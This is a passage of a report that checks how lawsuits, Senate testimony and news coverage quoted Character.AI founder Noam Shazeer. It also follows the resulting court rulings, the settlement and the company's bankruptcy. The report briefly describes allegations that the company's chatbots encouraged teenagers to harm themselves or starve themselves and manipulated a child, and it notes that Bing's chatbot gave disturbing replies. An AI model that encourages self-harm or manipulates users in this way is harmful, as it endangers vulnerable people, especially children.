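The best defence of the founders is that Google soon did what they had wanted. In early 2023, Fortune (2023) cited an internal memo telling one of the company's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. The company explained that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Google appears to have relaxed its safety standard within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's success, which supports Shazeer's view that the company had been weighing risk against gain all along.

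Google replied that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. It also gave Bard to testers before releasing it to the public. The worry about its brand proved justified, since Bard's rushed debut led to "a significant reputational hit", according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Bard was meant to answer questions with information from the web, so Google's willingness to release it is weak evidence about whether a companion for lonely people was ready.

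The stronger part of the defence is that companies learn things from real use that they cannot learn from testing. Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, and users soon reported disturbing conversations. Within weeks, Microsoft limited the length of chats to make such replies less likely. Character.AI had been open for five months by then and had its own filters, so it was well placed to learn that long conversations carried this risk. That August, Shazeer told Wang that many people were using the service "for hours a day", and that a longer memory would make it "way better".

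## How did lawsuits and critics use their words, and did they quote them accurately?

The founders' interviews reached the courts through three lawsuits. On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued the company, both founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), accused them of wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. (A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. It contains allegations, not findings.)

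Two Texas families sued the same defendants that December in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). They alleged that chatbots had encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and had manipulated and abused an 11-year-old girl. Lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented both Garcia and the Texas families, and they reused much of the text of Garcia's complaint. The cover of the Texas complaint carries the case number of Garcia's Florida suit.

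Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and both founders, but not Google, on 8 January 2026. His complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), accuses them of marketing a dangerous product to children as harmless entertainment. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first case by a state over harm from chatbots.

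American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own public statements against him. A founder's remark might show that he knew of a danger, or why he went ahead anyway. It might also tie him personally to the product, which plaintiffs need because a company normally shields its shareholders from liability. Almost all the remarks in these complaints are Shazeer's. The plaintiffs' case against De Freitas relied mainly on his work on Meena and his position in the company.

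### Remarks with the wrong date

In paragraph 39 of the Garcia complaint, the lawyers wrote that "before leaving Google" Shazeer had said in an interview that he could not "do anything fun" with language models there and wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. But their footnote cites an a16z video from September 2023, nearly two years after he left Google in November 2021, a date they give correctly two paragraphs later.

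The date matters because the lawyers alleged that the founders and Google had an understanding that the two men would leave to get around Google's policies. Shazeer was recalling events almost two years after leaving and a year after Character.AI opened. If he had publicly announced that he wanted to accelerate while still at Google, that would be good evidence for the allegation. His recollection is still evidence of his motive, but it can't show what Google knew in 2021.

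The complaint also gets the wording slightly wrong. In the transcript, Shazeer says there was too much brand risk in large companies to ever "launch anything fun". The complaint has "do" instead of "launch" and leaves out brand risk. This mistake hardly helps the plaintiffs, since "launch" would have better supported an argument that the release was reckless. The lawyers also added the object of the verb "accelerate".

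Seven weeks later, the lawyers repeated the date and wording in the Texas complaint. They added a line that Forbes Africa published in October 2023, in which Shazeer said he wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible.

The Texas complaint also dates Google's LaMDA paper to January 2021, a year too early. Kentucky's lawyers got the order of events wrong. They wrote that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, called it sentient in June 2022, and that the founders left "despite that knowledge", but the founders had left seven months before Lemoine spoke.

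All these mistakes move an event from after the founders left Google to before, which makes the two men look better warned, or more brazen, than the record shows. The mistakes are more likely careless than deliberate, because the complaints contain most of the correct dates. The misdated paper matters least, since the founders had worked on LaMDA before they left and presumably knew about its problems. They could also have taken Lemoine's claims as a warning before Character.AI opened in September 2022, but those claims can't explain why they left Google.

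### Accurate words, doubtful conclusions

Some of the quotations may be accurate but do not support the lawyers' conclusions. The Texas complaint cites a magazine article on the pressure AI companies feel to release a model "even if they're not sure if it's safe". It then says Shazeer "confirmed this fact" on Bloomberg in May 2023, when he said the most important thing was to get the product to customers "right now" and "let people figure out what it's good for". He was in a hurry, but the quoted sentence mentions neither investors nor safety, and being unsure what a product is good for is different from being unsure whether it is safe.

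The Garcia complaint also cites another remark from the same Bloomberg interview. Asked how the company would make money, Shazeer said it was starting with a premium model and would keep charging consumers as the product improved. The lawyers concluded that the company "claimed to still not know how it would monetize". Shazeer was vague about prices, but he did name a source of income.

Both complaints also quote Shazeer telling the Washington Post in October 2022 that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". This is better evidence of his state of mind at the launch, because he said it three weeks later. The lawyers did not mention that the same article describes the company's warnings to users and its removal of a Hitler character.

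When both complaints quote Shazeer describing Character.AI as a "full stack company", their only mistake is the source. They attribute the quote to 20VC, but their footnotes link to the a16z video. The lawyers used the passage because he calls the company "product first" in it, and their claims required Character.AI to be a product.

### What Kentucky quoted

Kentucky's lawyers accurately quoted Shazeer's No Priors answer about large companies in paragraph 23, including "I would guess", which shows that he was speculating about Google's reasons. They then wrote that he "continued" with the remark about building the thing and launching "as fast as we can", but a host had asked in between how he and De Freitas decided to leave. Joining the two answers makes the remark about speed sound like a direct reply to Google's caution. The distortion is small, though, because he had already said in the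 first answer that a startup could move faster.

Paragraph 12 is harder to judge. After accusing the defendants of subjecting Kentucky's children to an "uncontrolled experiment", the lawyers cite the January 2023 episode of Aarthi and Sriram's show and quote Shazeer as admitting that "[Character.AI] [is] really an experimental science", much like chemistry "in the days of alchemy". The lawyers supplied the bracketed subject and verb. Two ellipses separate the comparison to alchemy from the end of the quotation, where he talks about letting people use something "however they want".

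If Shazeer was describing research on neural networks, the comparison was ordinary. Researchers often find that a method works before they can explain why, and he later told Fortune that he attributed the success of language models to "divine benevolence". This reading is plausible because the episode was largely about the research behind ChatGPT. If he was describing the release of Character.AI, Kentucky's use of the remark is much fairer, and the final words do seem to be about a product. The recording should show which he meant. Until someone checks the bracketed version against it, that version is weak evidence that he regarded his users as experimental subjects.

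The most doubtful quotation is in paragraph 41, where the lawyers say that Shazeer "publicly acknowledged" that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". They cite no interview, and the phrase is not in the No Priors transcript or the transcripts of the a16z talk. Shazeer may have said it in one of the other recordings.

The earlier complaints suggest another possible origin. In October 2024 Garcia's lawyers wrote, without quotation marks, that Google's internal research had found the technology "too dangerous to launch". That December, the Texas complaint said that Google "deemed" the technology "too dangerous to be released", and that Shazeer had acknowledged its potential dangers in "several interviews", which it did not name. Paragraph 40 of the Kentucky complaint repeats this passage almost word for word, and paragraph 41 puts a similar phrase in quotation marks. So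 a lawyer's summary may have become a quotation as one complaint borrowed from another.

Paragraph 41 is also part of the argument that a Kentucky court has authority over Shazeer personally, so the phrase matters to that argument. Kentucky had better evidence available. De Freitas had co-signed Google's 2020 blog post, which gave safety and bias as reasons for not releasing a demo of Meena. Kentucky's lawyers did use the LaMDA paper, arguing that the founders launched Character.AI before completing the safety work they had "endorsed" in it. "Endorsed" is a strong word for two of roughly sixty authors, but the paper's warnings are at least specific and predate the launch.

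### In Congress and the press

Garcia used several of the remarks in her testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) correctly quotes the No Priors line about launching "as fast as we can" and cites the right episode. Garcia called it "reckless disregard for the safety of children", which is her conclusion, since Shazeer was explaining why he had started a company.

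She also told the senators that Shazeer had "bragged on podcasts" that the platform was designed to "replace your mom". Her footnote cites the Sunday Times episode whose title contains that phrase. She did not mention that when he used the line with Fortune, he called it a joke and immediately took it back, so a listener would have taken the line as a statement of the product's purpose.

Garcia's use of the phrase "product features" is a more serious problem. After describing sexually explicit messages that her son had received, she testified that the defendants "claim that such abuses are 'product features'", and cited the a16z talk. She most likely had in mind Shazeer's comment that making things up is "a feature" in an AI friend. He was talking about false statements in entertainment, and his company had a filter against pornography at the time. If that comment was her source, she attributed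 to him a defence of sexual messages to children that he did not make.

She also puts the average user at more than two hours a day, but the original figure was about two hours and covered only people who used the service on a given day.

In the New York Times article on Sewell's death, Roose quoted Shazeer's prediction that the technology would be "super, super helpful" to lonely or depressed people. None of the three complaints uses Shazeer's comments on loneliness in its account of how the company began. His comments on speed were more useful to the lawyers because they bear on what he did, while a hopeful prediction mostly shows that he was wrong or untested. Newspaper readers could see the contrast between that hope and the death of a lonely boy without any legal theory. Roose accurately presented the words as a prediction.

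### The founders' and Google's answers

The founders first responded that a Florida court had no authority over them. In January 2025 Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida. Garcia's lawyers did not dispute this but argued that the company was Shazeer and De Freitas's "alter ego", meaning that the two men dominated it so completely that it had no separate existence, and had used it for an improper purpose that caused the harm.

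Shazeer answered this theory in a renewed motion of August 2025, which Garcia attached to her testimony. His lawyers argued that the theory applies only to companies based in Florida, and that Character.AI was incorporated in Delaware and run from California. They also described Character.AI as an ordinary company with a board, its own accounts, about 150 employees when he left, and nearly $200 million from outside investors. They said the plaintiffs were trying to hold him liable merely because of his position. They expressed his sympathy for the family but denied that he could be liable for harm allegedly caused by the company's service.

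The motion also gives his sworn account of why he left Google. He said he wanted to push the AI industry forward and that an entertainment application would show how popular and useful the technology could be. This fits what he told a16z. His lawyers went further, writing that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" his decision.

That is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which Shazeer said he wanted a startup because large companies were too worried about their brands to launch anything fun. He could reply that brand risk is a commercial worry and not a safety policy. But Google's refusal to release LaMDA was part of his own explanation for leaving, whatever Google's reasons were. The interviews probably do more to undermine his later account than to prove that he knew the product would hurt anyone.

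His lawyers also argued that even if the founders had started the company to avoid Google's safety rules, doing so would not be the kind of fraud or abuse that lets a court disregard a company's separate existence.

Google denied making or distributing Character.AI, and argued that investing in a company and selling it computing services did not amount to helping it do wrong. In October 2026, a Google spokesman still said that Google had played no role in developing the products, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2026).

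### What the judge decided

In May 2025 Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress against the remaining defendants. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so she had no reason to check the quotations against the recordings.

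She found that some of the allegations "conceivably could support" the alter ego theory, including that the founders had personally coded much of the model and had formed the company to bypass Google's safety protocols. She therefore denied the founders' motions without deciding whether the two men belonged in the case, but let them try again after 90 days, during which Garcia's lawyers could gather evidence about jurisdiction.

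Some accounts made the ruling sound more final than it was. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing Garcia, announced that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction". Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the ruling allowed Garcia to sue them on product liability grounds. That was true at the time, but the judge had left open whether the founders could stay in the case.

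Her order quotes none of the founders' interviews, but in allowing the claims against Google, the court twice relied on the allegation that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The Texas complaint attributes those words to Myle Ott, a founding engineer at Character.AI, speaking in a promotional video for Google Cloud. The judge did not cite Shazeer's remarks about speed, though they may have mattered indirectly because the lawyers used them to support the allegation about bypassing Google's rules.

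### The settlement and the Kentucky case

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to Horwitz. The settlement meant that no jury would hear the recordings or Shazeer's explanation of them. No ruling on his renewed motion is known.

Kentucky's attorney general had blacked out many allegations in the January version of the lawsuit and filed an unredacted one on 7 October. It describes chatbots that told a user unhappy with their appearance to starve themselves and encouraged another who was thinking about self-harm. Horwitz said the circumstances of these chats were unclear, although the state alleges that at least some of the users were children. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour and reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company had since added safety measures.

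The chats date from 2025, when both founders were back at Google. They may show that the product was still dangerous, but they provide little evidence of what Shazeer or De Freitas knew in 2022. Kentucky still depends on the men's earlier work and public statements to show that.

Five days after the unredacted filing, the company petitioned for bankruptcy. Such a petition normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but American law lets governments continue suits to enforce laws such as consumer protection. The pause still applies to collecting any money they win. The petition does not cover the company's founders, so it does not by itself stop the case against them.

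Kentucky's attorney general was one of 40 who told the bankruptcy court on 14 October that any sale must protect children and users' private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the states reserved the right to challenge a sale. Their notice cites Kentucky's complaint but is not a new lawsuit or a formal objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. On 7 December, Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reported finding no court ruling on Kentucky's allegations.
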